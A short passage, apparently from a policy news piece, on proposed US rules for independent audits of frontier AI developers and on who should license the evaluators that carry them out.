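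Illinois will require yearly independent audits of the largest developers from 2028, and a bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments twice a year by evaluators that the Commerce Department licenses. A separate draft bill would have the US center license evaluators instead. The center would then choose private evaluators while running its own tests. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that licenses evaluators should not also evaluate models.
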